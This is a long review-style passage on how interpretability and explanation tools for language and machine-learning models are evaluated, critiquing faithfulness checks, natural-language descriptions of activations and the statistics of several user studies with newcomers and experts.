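A fluent explanation can be wrong, so Eidt and Feldhus built an automatic faithfulness check. The vision-language model first splits its explanation into separate claims. A program compares claims about numbers, such as which layer had the highest activation, with the stored data. For vaguer claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", the model itself assesses whether the claim is plausible given the data. The user sees each claim marked as verified or contradicted, with the evidence.

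| Analysis | Claims verified | Range across types of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution heatmaps | 181 of 204 | 86.8% to 91.8% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 | 91.7% to 100% |
| Circuit graphs | 297 of 308 | 96.0% to 97.8% |

(In their text, Eidt and Feldhus call the circuit scores uniformly perfect, which their own table contradicts.)

At the lowest score, 86.8%, a newcomer would encounter a fair number of errors. One published heatmap explanation contains seven claims. If each claim independently has a 13.2% chance of being wrong, about 63% of explanations of that length would contain at least one mistake. Marking the contradicted claims is therefore useful, although deleting or correcting them would help the reader more.

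The higher scores for circuits are harder to trust, because the same model writes the feature labels, writes the explanation and judges some of the claims. When the explanation mentions "country-related terms" in layer 10, the check confirms only that a feature there has that label, not that the label is right. Fixed settings and strict rules make the fact-checker's verdicts more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

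Some published verdicts show this. The checker approved the claim that "The high activation levels suggest a strong confidence in the model's output" on the general principle that late layers bring information together. That principle has nothing to do with confidence, which one would look for in the next-token probabilities. The checker also approved a claim that the word "of" helped ensure that the model answered "Paris", because the word's average attribution score was above a threshold. A score above the threshold doesn't establish that the word helped cause the answer.

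Heatmap explanations may score lower partly because they make more claims that a program can prove wrong. Researchers could test this by inserting false claims into the explanations and counting how many the checker catches. Until then, the percentages mainly measure how often the text agrees with ELIA's data and labels, and they probably overstate how well the text describes the model.

Eidt and Feldhus also disabled the features and paths in their circuits, and the answer's probability changed much more than when they disabled random ones. This is good evidence that the graphs contain parts that affect the answer, but it provides little evidence about the paragraphs beside the graphs.

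### Explanations generated directly from activations

Newer methods replace the chart with a language model trained to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model whose prompt contains another model's activations in place of some words, along with an ordinary question about them. Its training includes tasks with known answers, such as working out which tokens came before or after the activation. This approach is attractive for newcomers because they could ask what a cell in a grid contains.

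A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions are readable and informative but also contain demonstrably false claims about the input text, and that more training doesn't reduce the rate of these claims.

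Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding the activation is the wrong test because a description can identify something and still be false. Everybody in a village may know which building "the doctor's house" is, even if no doctor has lived there for years. Similarly, a sentence can contain enough information to rebuild an activation while giving the wrong account of what the activation does.

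Their objection is about what the training rewards, so it doesn't show that most descriptions are false. But it matters more for non-experts, because a researcher can treat a description as a hypothesis and test it with a patch, whereas a newcomer is likely to take it as the answer.

### Whether words can replace a display

A designer may wonder whether newcomers need a chart if a model can explain the results. The available comparisons concern programs that make predictions from a table of data, and none tests displays of a language model's layers. They still show what happens when people ask questions in words.

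*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard. Both explained the same heart-disease classifier, a simple decision tree, using the same methods. The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but discarded five responses that showed signs of AI-written answers or other bad faith.

Each of the remaining five used both tools. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four answered correctly with the chat assistant and none did with the dashboard. With the dashboard, all five gave the most important feature for patients in general, which was shown next to the individual patient's chart. The difference seems to reflect a fault in the dashboard's layout as much as an advantage of conversation. Hiding the general chart whenever someone selects a patient might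 fix this fault.

The chat assistant also confused one participant. When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, they said it was Gemini, the language model running the chat. ELIA could easily cause the same mistake because it also uses one model to describe another.

Participants generally found the assistant clearer and easier to use, but typically trusted the two tools equally. All three interviewees wanted the tools combined. Five people are too few to show how common these views are. Unlike ELIA's, the assistant's language model never saw the results. It only chose which analysis to run, and fixed templates presented the output. The assistant's success therefore doesn't show that machine-written explanations are reliable.

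Two larger experiments had less encouraging results for conversation. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people the same charts of a deliberately flawed model that predicted bicycle rentals. Half could ask a language model about the charts, and the others had a fixed page of questions and answers.

| Measure | Chat assistant | Fixed page |
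|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about the model's errors answered correctly | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in participants' own predictions (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but these results are preliminary and a modest benefit could have gone undetected in this sample. Many participants also seem to have made little use of the help they had. Still, a well-written page of answers takes much less work to build and check than a chatbot, so it's sensible to try first.

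He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied 306 people who judged loan applications with advice from a program that was right 70% of the time. Their test did not support the hypothesis that conversation improves understanding, although they report in the abstract that it does. The group whose chat ran on a language model did significantly worse than the dashboard group at identifying the features that mattered.

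People using the language model also gave in to wrong advice more easily. When they had first made the right decision and the program then gave wrong advice, they kept their own answer about 11% of the time, compared with 29% for people using the dashboard and 57% for people who saw no explanations. Any explanation seems to have made bad advice more persuasive, and fluent conversation increased this effect.

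*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes agentic interpretability, in which the model under study explains itself over many turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows, offers clarifications without being asked and adjusts its explanations accordingly. A nurse and a programmer could then receive different explanations of the same behaviour, which a fixed display cannot provide.

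This is a position paper with no user study, and Kim and colleagues openly acknowledge the limitations of their approach. A conversation may leave out important behaviour that direct inspection would reveal. The approach also relies on a cooperative model, so they consider inspection better for high-stakes safety work. Even a cooperative model often cannot accurately explain why it behaves as it does. And because each conversation is different, two people have no common picture to examine and debate.

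For the last problem, they suggest ending with a written summary people can share. They also propose judging an explanation by whether the person can then predict what the model will do with new inputs. This test would work equally well for a grid or a heatmap.

In one proposal, researchers would question a model while altering its internal activations, then compare its account with what happens. A simpler version for newcomers could place a chat assistant beside the PatchLens grid. The assistant could answer a question about the Colosseum by highlighting the relevant cell and proposing a patch, and the learner could drag the cell across to test the explanation.

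## Testing a tool with newcomers

A newcomer who drags a cell across the PatchLens grid and sees "Rome" change to "Paris" may have understood activation patching or just enjoyed the effect. Asking people whether they liked the tool won't show which. A quiz can help, but its result depends on what the researchers compare the tool with, whom they exclude and what they ask.

### Asking people what they prefer

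Before their main trial, Cho and colleagues gave 145 people both Transformer Explainer and a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. They also rated it significantly higher on most usability questions, including enjoyment and whether they would recommend it. The ratings for "easy to use" and "easy to understand" left more room for improvement, and some people didn't know what to look at first.

These complaints were more useful than the 74% figure because they led the team to add the 20-page guide. Participants in the later trial rated the guide the most helpful feature, and almost no one complained about not knowing where to start. But the later trial recruited different people and had no group without the guide, so we can't tell whether the guide raised anyone's score.

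Preferences also depend on who is asked. *NeuroViz* (2026) presents a tool for visualising training and reports a study in which 31 graduate students tried seven teaching tools, including Transformer Explainer, TensorFlow Playground and CNN Explainer. All of the students had already studied neural networks, and 39% reported advanced experience with machine learning. People with this background can spot a misleading diagram, but they can't easily predict where a newcomer will get stuck.

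### The System Usability Scale

Many teams measure ease of use with the System Usability Scale (SUS), a questionnaire of ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). As the University of Bologna's *System Usability Scale* explains, the odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones negative. The score combines them so that a higher number is always better:

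$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left(\sum_{i\ \text{odd}} (r_i - 1) + \sum_{i\ \text{even}} (5 - r_i)\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating of statement *i*. Someone who chooses 3 for every statement scores 50, as does someone who carelessly chooses 4 for every statement. Giving 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one produces a score of 75. Scores range from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages. The usual benchmark is 68, roughly the average for products tested this way.

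Lincroft and colleagues used the scale in a pilot of PatchLens with ten philosophy graduate students. An instructor gave the students a short introduction, and they then had two hours with the tool and a worksheet. The nine who completed the questionnaire gave PatchLens an average score of 51.9, close to the score of someone with no opinion either way. Individual scores ranged from 32.5 to 75.

Nine people are too few to measure usability precisely, so the team relied on their comments to decide what to change. The students couldn't find their way around the tool without outside help, so the team built that help into it as a walkthrough. Two students lost confidence in PatchLens after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output, and the team fixed that bug. Two found the screen crowded, but the team kept the grid dense because users need to see many layers at once to follow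 how a prediction develops.

The scale suits some audiences better than others. The first statement in the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) is "I think that I would like to use this system frequently." An engineer who debugs models every week can answer that sensibly, but a newcomer who has understood transformers after 40 minutes may have no reason to use the tool again. Strongly disagreeing instead of strongly agreeing lowers the score by 10 points. A low score for a teaching tool is therefore a reason to read the individual answers before redesigning it.

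### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

For their main trial, Cho and colleagues randomly assigned people to use Transformer Explainer, read a blog post about GPT-2 or watch a video series by the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut irrelevant parts of the blog and the video, such as a passage on image generation, and let everyone study for up to 45 minutes. Participants then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions on topics such as what queries, keys and values do and why a model uses several attention heads.

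The final analysis included 90 people, 30 in each group. Those who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. They did significantly better than either the blog group or the video group (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

This is the best evidence so far that an interactive display of a transformer can teach newcomers more than good conventional material. The comparison was demanding because the video series had more than 7.5 million views and the blog was a top search result. But three choices in the analysis make the result less certain than it would seem from the p-values.

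#### One-sided tests

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the materials taught equally well. Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in favour of their tool. An ordinary two-sided test also counts differences in the other direction, which roughly doubles the p-value for tests like these.

Doubling the quiz result's p-value of 0.021 gives 0.042, which is still below the conventional limit of 0.05. Participants also rated their learning experience more highly with the tool than with the blog (p = 0.026) or the video (p = 0.033), and found the tool less mentally demanding than the blog (p = 0.044). Doubling would raise all three of these values above 0.05.

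A one-sided test makes sense if nobody would care about a result in the opposite direction. Here a teacher would care, because they would have good reason to assign a blog post that taught better than the tool.

#### People left out after they had started

Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the trial's 128 initial participants (30%). To be included, participants had to answer at least two of three simple questions about the material they had studied, such as one about the range of the temperature slider. The researchers also removed people who rushed through the quiz or spent five minutes or less on the material.

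Checking for attention is reasonable in an online study that pays people, but these checks came after the random assignment and differed between groups, so they could have removed different kinds of people from each. Suppose the tool and the video teach equally well, and each group starts with 20 people who will score 50% and 20 who will score 80%. If the tool's check removes ten of the weaker people, that group's average rises from 65% to 70%. If the video's check removes five of each kind, the video group's average stays at 65%, and the tool appears to be five points better.

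The bias could also be in the other direction. If a dull blog post makes weak readers give up early, excluding them makes the blog look better than it is. Cho and colleagues don't break down the 38 exclusions by group or report the scores with everyone included, so it's hard to know which way the exclusions skewed the result.

#### A quiz on the designers' own objectives

Cho and colleagues chose the quiz's six learning objectives with the three instructors who had advised on the tool, two of whom were co-authors. The questions covered only ideas that appeared in all three materials, so no group was tested on a topic it hadn't seen. Even so, a team will naturally think the most important ideas are the ones its own tool was built to explain.

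The tool outperformed the blog most clearly on the question about temperature and top-k (p = 0.011), settings that users could try out with sliders. It outperformed the video most clearly on the overall architecture (p = 0.026). The results on attention were not quite statistically significant. With about a dozen such comparisons, one or two could easily have low p-values by chance.

Scores were lower on the MLP, the one objective without interactive elements, and Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction produced the gains elsewhere. The MLP could also be harder to understand. A better test would be whether the tool's lead over the blog and the video is smaller for the MLP than for the other objectives.

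A team could reduce this problem by asking an instructor who has never seen the tool to write the quiz. The quiz could also include a question that requires learners to apply an idea, for example by predicting what will happen to a new sentence when the temperature falls.

### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

The next trial compared two interactive tools. Lincroft and colleagues assigned people at random to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer and analysed the results of 61 of them, 32 with PatchLens and 29 with its rival. The quiz had 13 questions, most of them about how chatbots produce text and not about the parts of a transformer. One asked what "99% sure" means when a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. (The figure is generated text, like the rest of the sentence.)

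PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. Random guessing would give 3.25. The difference of −1.22 has a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

#### Why nobody won and nobody drew

The interval runs from a third of a question in PatchLens's favour to nearly three questions in Transformer Explainer's favour, a difference that would matter to any teacher. It includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish that Transformer Explainer taught more.

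The trial doesn't establish that the tools are equally good either. With this many people and scores this spread out, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions. If Transformer Explainer really were better by 1.22 questions, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 200 people.

To show that two tools are about equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If they chose one question, the whole interval would have to lie between −1 and 1. The interval in this trial is more than three questions wide, so it could not have fit in that range whatever the averages were.

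Lincroft and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive. It does rule out a large advantage for PatchLens, though, and their alternative analyses all favour Transformer Explainer:

| Analysis | Difference in questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 questions, 61 people | −1.22 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without one question about weights | −0.91 (of 12) | −2.36 to 0.54 |
| Adjusted for differences between the groups at the start | −1.28 | −3.07 to 0.51 |
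| With six excluded people restored | −0.54 | −2.08 to 0.99 |

A teacher who had to choose between the two today, solely on the basis of the quiz, should probably choose Transformer Explainer.

#### One word and six people

The question about weights concerns a user who puts three labelled film reviews in a prompt before asking about a fourth. The correct answer is that the model takes the examples as input without changing its weights. PatchLens teaches this idea with examples, but its guided activity never uses the word "weights", so a user could understand the idea and still get the question wrong. This one question accounts for a quarter of the difference between the groups.

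The last row of the table is more striking, because restoring six people to a group of 61 cuts the difference by more than half. Four of the six were the people who had changed their stated AI background until they passed the screening, and three of those four had used PatchLens. They may have known more about AI than they finally admitted, which would explain why including them raises the PatchLens average. Lincroft and colleagues had good reason to exclude them, but since six exclusions can change a result this much, the 38 exclusions in the Transformer Explainer trial should have been checked in the same way.

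The groups also differed noticeably despite random assignment. People in the Transformer Explainer group had been more interested in learning about AI, while the PatchLens group had seen more about AI in the media and used it somewhat more often. Such differences are common in small trials because random assignment evens them out only when the groups are large.

### What people did with the two tools

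The quiz was inconclusive, but 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the tools start. PatchLens can't display anything until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its guided activity suggests that learners try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a default sentence on the screen, and nine people never ran a prompt. Of the 27 prompts its users ran, 26 only added words to that sentence. The result therefore shows that newcomers will write prompts when a tool requires and encourages it, but not that PatchLens made them more curious.

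In Cho and colleagues' trial, participants ranked entering their own text among the most helpful features of Transformer Explainer. Those ratings may not mean that most visitors will use the text box. If designers want them to, the tool could open with an empty box, or the guide could prompt visitors to enter a sentence before moving on.

PatchLens users mostly wrote prompts that followed the patterns in the guided activity. One participant turned the unit about a favourite colour into "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday." Another applied the pattern from a unit on false arithmetic to language, starting with a sentence about cats being made of small mice. Since learners reuse the questions they have seen, a designer should choose examples that still make good experiments when learners adapt them to a different subject.

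#### Effort and usability

Lincroft and colleagues also asked people to rate effort from 0 to 10. The median was 7 for PatchLens and 8 for Transformer Explainer (p = .009). Of the four measures of people's experience, only effort differed clearly between the tools. The difference would remain significant after multiplying the p-value by four to account for the four measures.

Needing less effort to use a tool is an advantage only if people learn as much from it. PatchLens introduces much less terminology, so its users may have found it easier partly because they had less to learn.

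PatchLens scored 59.1 on the System Usability Scale, and both tools scored below the benchmark of 68. PatchLens's score was 7.2 points higher than in the pilot, but the pilot's participants were philosophy students with an instructor in the room, so the redesign may not explain the increase.

The written comments suggest that the tools need different improvements. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned difficulty operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. About a tenth of PatchLens users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 45% of Transformer Explainer users. These are useful hints, but the answers averaged only about 15 words, and the two researchers who classified them often disagreed before discussing them.

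### Why a trial needs a group that gets no teaching

Neither trial tested people's knowledge beforehand or included a group without teaching material, so the trials can show which group knew more afterwards but not how much anyone learned. Most participants in the PatchLens trial used generative AI several times a week and may have known some of the answers already.

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 605 people, each assigned to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity or the way datasets represent the world. For each topic, one group used an interactive web page, another read a PDF of the same material and a third got no tutorial. Everyone answered questions about a realistic scenario before and after.

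Scores on language models fell in all three groups, significantly for the people given the interactive page or the PDF (p = .01 for each) but not for those given no tutorial (p = .11). Afterwards, the groups scored 66%, 68% and 63%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the display may have been the problem. The page let people blank out a word in a sentence and see which words the model would put there, but didn't show the model's internal state.

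Scores may have fallen because the second set of questions was harder, rather than because people's understanding got worse, which both explanations assume. The questions before the tutorial were about a model that summarises scientific papers, while those afterwards were about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a legal brief. If the second set was harder, scores could fall even if everybody had learned something. The lower scores in the untaught group fit this explanation, since those people are unlikely to have forgotten what they knew about chatbots during the survey.

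The same problem can make a tutorial look wonderful. These are the results for fairness:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive page | 47% | 77% | +30 points |
| PDF | 41% | 70% | +29 points |
| No tutorial | 39% | 75% | +36 points |

The people in the last row, who learned nothing from a tutorial, improved the most. The second set of questions was therefore probably easier, which makes the other groups' improvement weak evidence that either tutorial worked. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving half of each group the two sets of questions in the reverse order.

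Zhao and colleagues report that interactive pages effectively improve AI literacy, based mainly on score gains within the groups that used them. But when they compared final scores across all topics, adjusting for starting scores, neither the PDF group nor the untaught group did significantly worse than the interactive group. The strongest result in favour of teaching came from questions on the other three topics, where the untaught group did significantly worse than people who had used an interactive page (p = .001). The PDF group did not do significantly worse on those questions, so the result supports having a tutorial more than making it interactive.

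They also tested for transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new topic. Transfer counted as successful if a group's scores on its own topic and on the others did not differ significantly. By this rule, the people who used the interactive page on language models counted as having transferred their knowledge very well (p = 0.96), although their scores on language models had just fallen. A group that did equally badly on every topic would also pass. The rule mistakes the lack of a significant difference for evidence that the scores are equal, as does calling the PatchLens trial a draw.

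### Feeling that one understands

Asking learners how well they understand something is much easier than writing a good quiz, but the material they say they understand best may not be the material that leads to the highest quiz scores.

In Cho and colleagues' trial, people who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used Transformer Explainer, but they scored as low on the quiz as the blog readers. The researchers suspect an illusion of understanding, in which a smooth story leaves viewers feeling that they could explain the material themselves. One viewer who rated their understanding 4 out of 5 said, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details."

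Another, simpler explanation for that comment is that the viewer understood the video but then forgot it. If so, a short quiz between chapters could help, as several viewers suggested. An open-book quiz would help to distinguish forgetting from not understanding, because viewers who only forgot the details should do much better with the video available, and those who never understood the material would gain less.

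The PatchLens trial produced a similar mismatch. PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5), but answered fewer quiz questions correctly (57% versus 67%). They gave these ratings immediately after the quiz, which might have been expected to show them what they didn't know. Both differences are uncertain, so we can't conclude that PatchLens makes people overconfident. But a team that had collected only the ratings would have had no reason to suspect that its tool might teach less effectively than the other.

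Zhao and colleagues found that among people who used the interactive page on language models, average self-rated AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 while their quiz scores fell. This may be partly because the ratings covered broad abilities, such as using AI to make everyday life easier, while the quiz covered one specific scenario.

In both groups of the PatchLens trial, people who rated themselves more highly tended to score better on the quiz, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But their ratings didn't reliably show which topics they had understood. Fifteen of the 61 participants gave the same rating for all nine learning objectives. A designer who wants to know which part of a tool to improve therefore needs the answers to each quiz question.

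All of these studies tested people within minutes after they used the material, so they can't show what anyone remembered a week later. Repeating even a short quiz by email would begin to show this, provided the researchers reported how many people in each group replied.

### What 490,000 users show

Transformer Explainer has attracted far more people than any trial could. Cho and colleagues reported 125,000 users in a paper published in April 2025, and more than 490,000, from over 200 countries, in their 2026 paper on the trial. Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human* later put the total above 563,000.

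These numbers are good evidence that many people want to see inside a language model and will open a free tool that needs no installation. They also show that running the model in each visitor's browser works at this scale. Universities have adopted the tool in courses, which suggests some instructors find it useful.

The numbers don't show how many users were non-experts, how long they stayed or whether they learned anything. Georgia Tech quotes Polo Chau, who supervised the project, as saying that the tool has reached "over half a million learners worldwide", but not all users are necessarily learners. In the trial, Cho and colleagues excluded anyone who spent five minutes or less on the material, whereas an ordinary count of users would include them.

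The video series had about 15 times as many views as the tool had users, but its viewers scored lower on the quiz than the tool's users did.

More detailed records would help a little. A team could count how many visitors open the attention view, change the temperature or reach the last page of the guide, and could rewrite a page where most people leave. But activity is a poor substitute for a test. Zhao and colleagues logged what people did on the interactive pages and found mostly weak or non-significant links between how much they did and how much their scores improved.

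With this many visitors, a team could instead show two quiz questions to a small random sample, asking some people on arrival and others after they finish the guide. The people who finish would be keener than those who have just arrived, so the tool wouldn't be the only reason for a higher score at the end. A low score on one question would still show the team what to fix next.

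## Testing a tool with experts

Researchers can test newcomers with a quiz on what attention heads do. An engineer with a faulty model, however, is looking for a fault that often nobody, including the people testing the tool, knows beforehand. Researchers therefore usually evaluate expert tools with a case study. They let a few specialists use the tool to explore a model while thinking aloud, then write up the best of their discoveries. Interviews and rating scales often follow.

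Studies also stay small because experts are hard to find. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) needed data scientists who would work through a task on video. Their first call, on public forums and LinkedIn, drew 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of these people knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study, so the team discarded the whole round. A second call, mainly through university newsletters and professional networks, drew 290 responses. Of these respondents, 108 qualified and 23 took part. The researchers counted 12 of the 23 as experts.

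A case study can show designers what to change, as it did for ActiVis and LSTMVis. It is weaker evidence that a tool works, because a working tool has to lead experts to true discoveries they would otherwise have missed. The makers of HeadVis tested their idea about foreign cities on 185 sentences, which is good evidence that they had found something real, but doesn't show that they needed HeadVis to find it. *Complex Cognition* (2026) argues that only user experiments can reliably show that a visual analysis system improves people's work, and reports that researchers still rely mainly on case studies and interviews.

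In the evaluation of *XALIGN* (2026), a display of the features behind a model's predictions, all three participants agreed that it would help them avoid over-trusting a model. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. These ratings don't show whether the display affects anyone's trust. To find out, the researchers would have to include some wrong predictions and see which participants accept them.

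### What 52 papers measured

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on visualisation tools for machine learning, spending two to three hours on each. The sample includes the papers on ActiVis, LSTMVis and the TensorFlow graph visualiser.

Most of the 52 teams (76.9%) consulted experts when deciding what their tool should do. Half of all 52 consulted machine-learning experts, but only five consulted both machine-learning and domain experts, although many of the tools required both kinds of knowledge. These early studies had between 2 and 20 participants, and in three papers the authors were the experts.

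Several teams then asked the same experts to evaluate the finished tool. An expert who asked for a feature will probably be pleased to see it, and after months of meetings will need much less instruction than a new user.

Every paper included a case study, but few measured what the tool achieved:

| What the paper reported | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
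| An action that an insight led to, or could lead to | 42 |
| An action that somebody really took | 27 |
| An action that an expert took, as opposed to the authors | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its training | 19 |
| Users' measured performance | 8 |

More than 60% of the papers gave no concrete evidence that the tool had affected a model. This figure is slightly unfair because the sample includes CNN Explainer and GAN Lab, which are for teaching, but most of the teams did set out to improve models. Even the 19 papers that reported an effect don't necessarily show that the tool caused it, since an expert who spends an afternoon on a model may well raise its accuracy without the tool.

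Many teams also demonstrated their tools on very familiar data. Nine papers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and six used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits common in introductory machine-learning courses. Researchers already know which digits a model is likely to confuse, so when a tool shows this again, it passes a useful check for errors, but they don't learn anything new.

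Subramonyam and Hullman also object that the papers rarely say how long it took to find the examples they describe. Suppose a useless tool produces a convincing pattern by chance in one session in ten. A team that runs 20 sessions has an 88% chance of seeing at least one, which is enough for a case study. Readers could judge the example much better if the paper mentioned the other 19 sessions.

### Planting faults and seeing who notices

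In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) avoided much of this uncertainty by giving practitioners data with known faults. Their models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models weren't neural networks, so the results apply to tools like HeadVis only by analogy. But the study's charts resemble attribution heatmaps because they show how much each input contributed to a prediction.

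Each participant used one of two tools. The first displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which computes a separate score for each feature and adds them up:

$$\text{total} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here *b* is a fixed starting value. Each *f* is a curve for one feature, such as age. Suppose *b* is −1 and a person gets 0.8 for age, 0.5 for education and −0.3 for working hours. The total is 0, which the model converts into a 50% probability of a high income. The 0.8 for age is neither a probability nor a prediction. The second tool, SHAP, divides the credit for a more complicated model's prediction among the features and displays similar scores.

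#### Eleven people with a working tool

The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they faced in their work, then built six such problems into the task. Eleven people at a large technology company explored the data and the model with one of the tools. They had a printed tutorial, and questions directed them to each problem.

| Problem | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
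| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty mistakes are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| For 10% of high earners, the age had been replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

The last four rows list faults in the data itself. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice one, and they did so 11 times, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

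The false ages produced a sharp peak at 38 in the chart of age against income. One participant accepted the peak, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Even a chart that shows a data error clearly can fail if the user mistakes the error for a real pattern.

#### A survey with scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, who saw the charts but couldn't operate the tools. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

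People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model. But they rated the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it.

Few people could say what the charts showed. For the chart of a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and 16.4% described it partly accurately. More than half misunderstood it, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. For the chart of overall importance, only 1.9% gave an accurate description.

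Those percentages probably understate what people knew, because some participants only repeated the axis title and may have understood more than they typed. The survey also accepted anyone who rated their experience at 3 out of 7 or higher, including some people with only a few months of practice. Participants with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Still, the tools were intended for all of these people, so designers can't assume from someone's job title that they will read an axis correctly.

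### Comparing a tool with no tool

The 2020 study couldn't show whether people would have done better without the charts. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 119 practitioners and much the same census data. One group worked in an ordinary programming notebook and had to make any charts themselves. Two groups got ready-made GAM or SHAP charts, and two got interactive tools built on the same methods. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

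| Group | Correct answers | Average minutes on the questions | Effort, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook only | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive, GAM) | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool (interactive, SHAP) | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The notebook group did significantly better than each of the others. Two of the five options counted as correct for every question, so random guessing would give 40%, and the people with tools barely exceeded that. But they chose the plainly wrong option only 15% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and often picked a wrong answer that looked right on the chart, so they weren't guessing at random.

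Kaur and colleagues explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for an answer that seems good enough because they have limited time and attention. A ready-made chart provides such an answer quickly. The researchers had hoped interactive tools would make people think harder, but participants found the extra controls burdensome and were no more accurate.

The questions may exaggerate the harm. The researchers gave each one a wrong option meant to tempt people looking at the charts, which the notebook group didn't see by default. That group also received hints, some with code for finding the important features. A fairer test would include as many wrong options meant to tempt people who write their own code. The experiment still shows that experienced users can do worse with a polished tool, which the usual case study could not have shown.

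Usability scores would have been little help in spotting the problem. People who found their set-up easier to use put in less effort, and those who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate.

Experts can also trust a tool too little. The experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study were sceptical of SHAP and often ignored it in favour of their own code. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two of the 12 correctly told the sources apart. Researchers who plant a fault should therefore ask participants where they think it lies, as well as whether they noticed anything odd.

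### ExCritique against a spreadsheet

Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) compared a new interface, *ExCritique*, with something practitioners might realistically use instead. ExCritique helps people check the written explanations that a vision-language model gives for its answers to questions about images, along with three automated scores for each explanation. It doesn't show a network's activations.

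The scores need checking because they can be misleading. In one example, the model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the correct answer was competitive. The explanation still got a perfect score for covering the relevant concepts because it mentioned both animals.

ExCritique shows how each score is distributed across the dataset, and a map places similar examples near each other. Users can select a range on each distribution, such as high on one score and low on another, and open the matching examples. The baseline was a spreadsheet-style table with the same images, explanations, scores and supporting evidence. Users could sort the table and see the overall distributions, but couldn't use the charts to filter it.

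Sixteen people used each interface for ten minutes, with a different dataset each time. Twelve were PhD students, and only two were research scientists in industry. Hossain and colleagues varied the order of the interfaces and the dataset paired with each, so practice or an easier dataset shouldn't consistently favour one interface. Because the two interfaces held the same information, the comparison mainly tests the interactive displays.

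| Measure | ExCritique | Baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible problems identified | 2.44 | 1.69 | .04 |
| Examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 | .312 |
| Understanding of explanation quality (median, out of 7) | 6.5 | 5.5 | .015 |
| Efficiency of evaluation (out of 7) | not reported | not reported | .150 |
| System Usability Scale | 69.7 | 72.5 | not reported |

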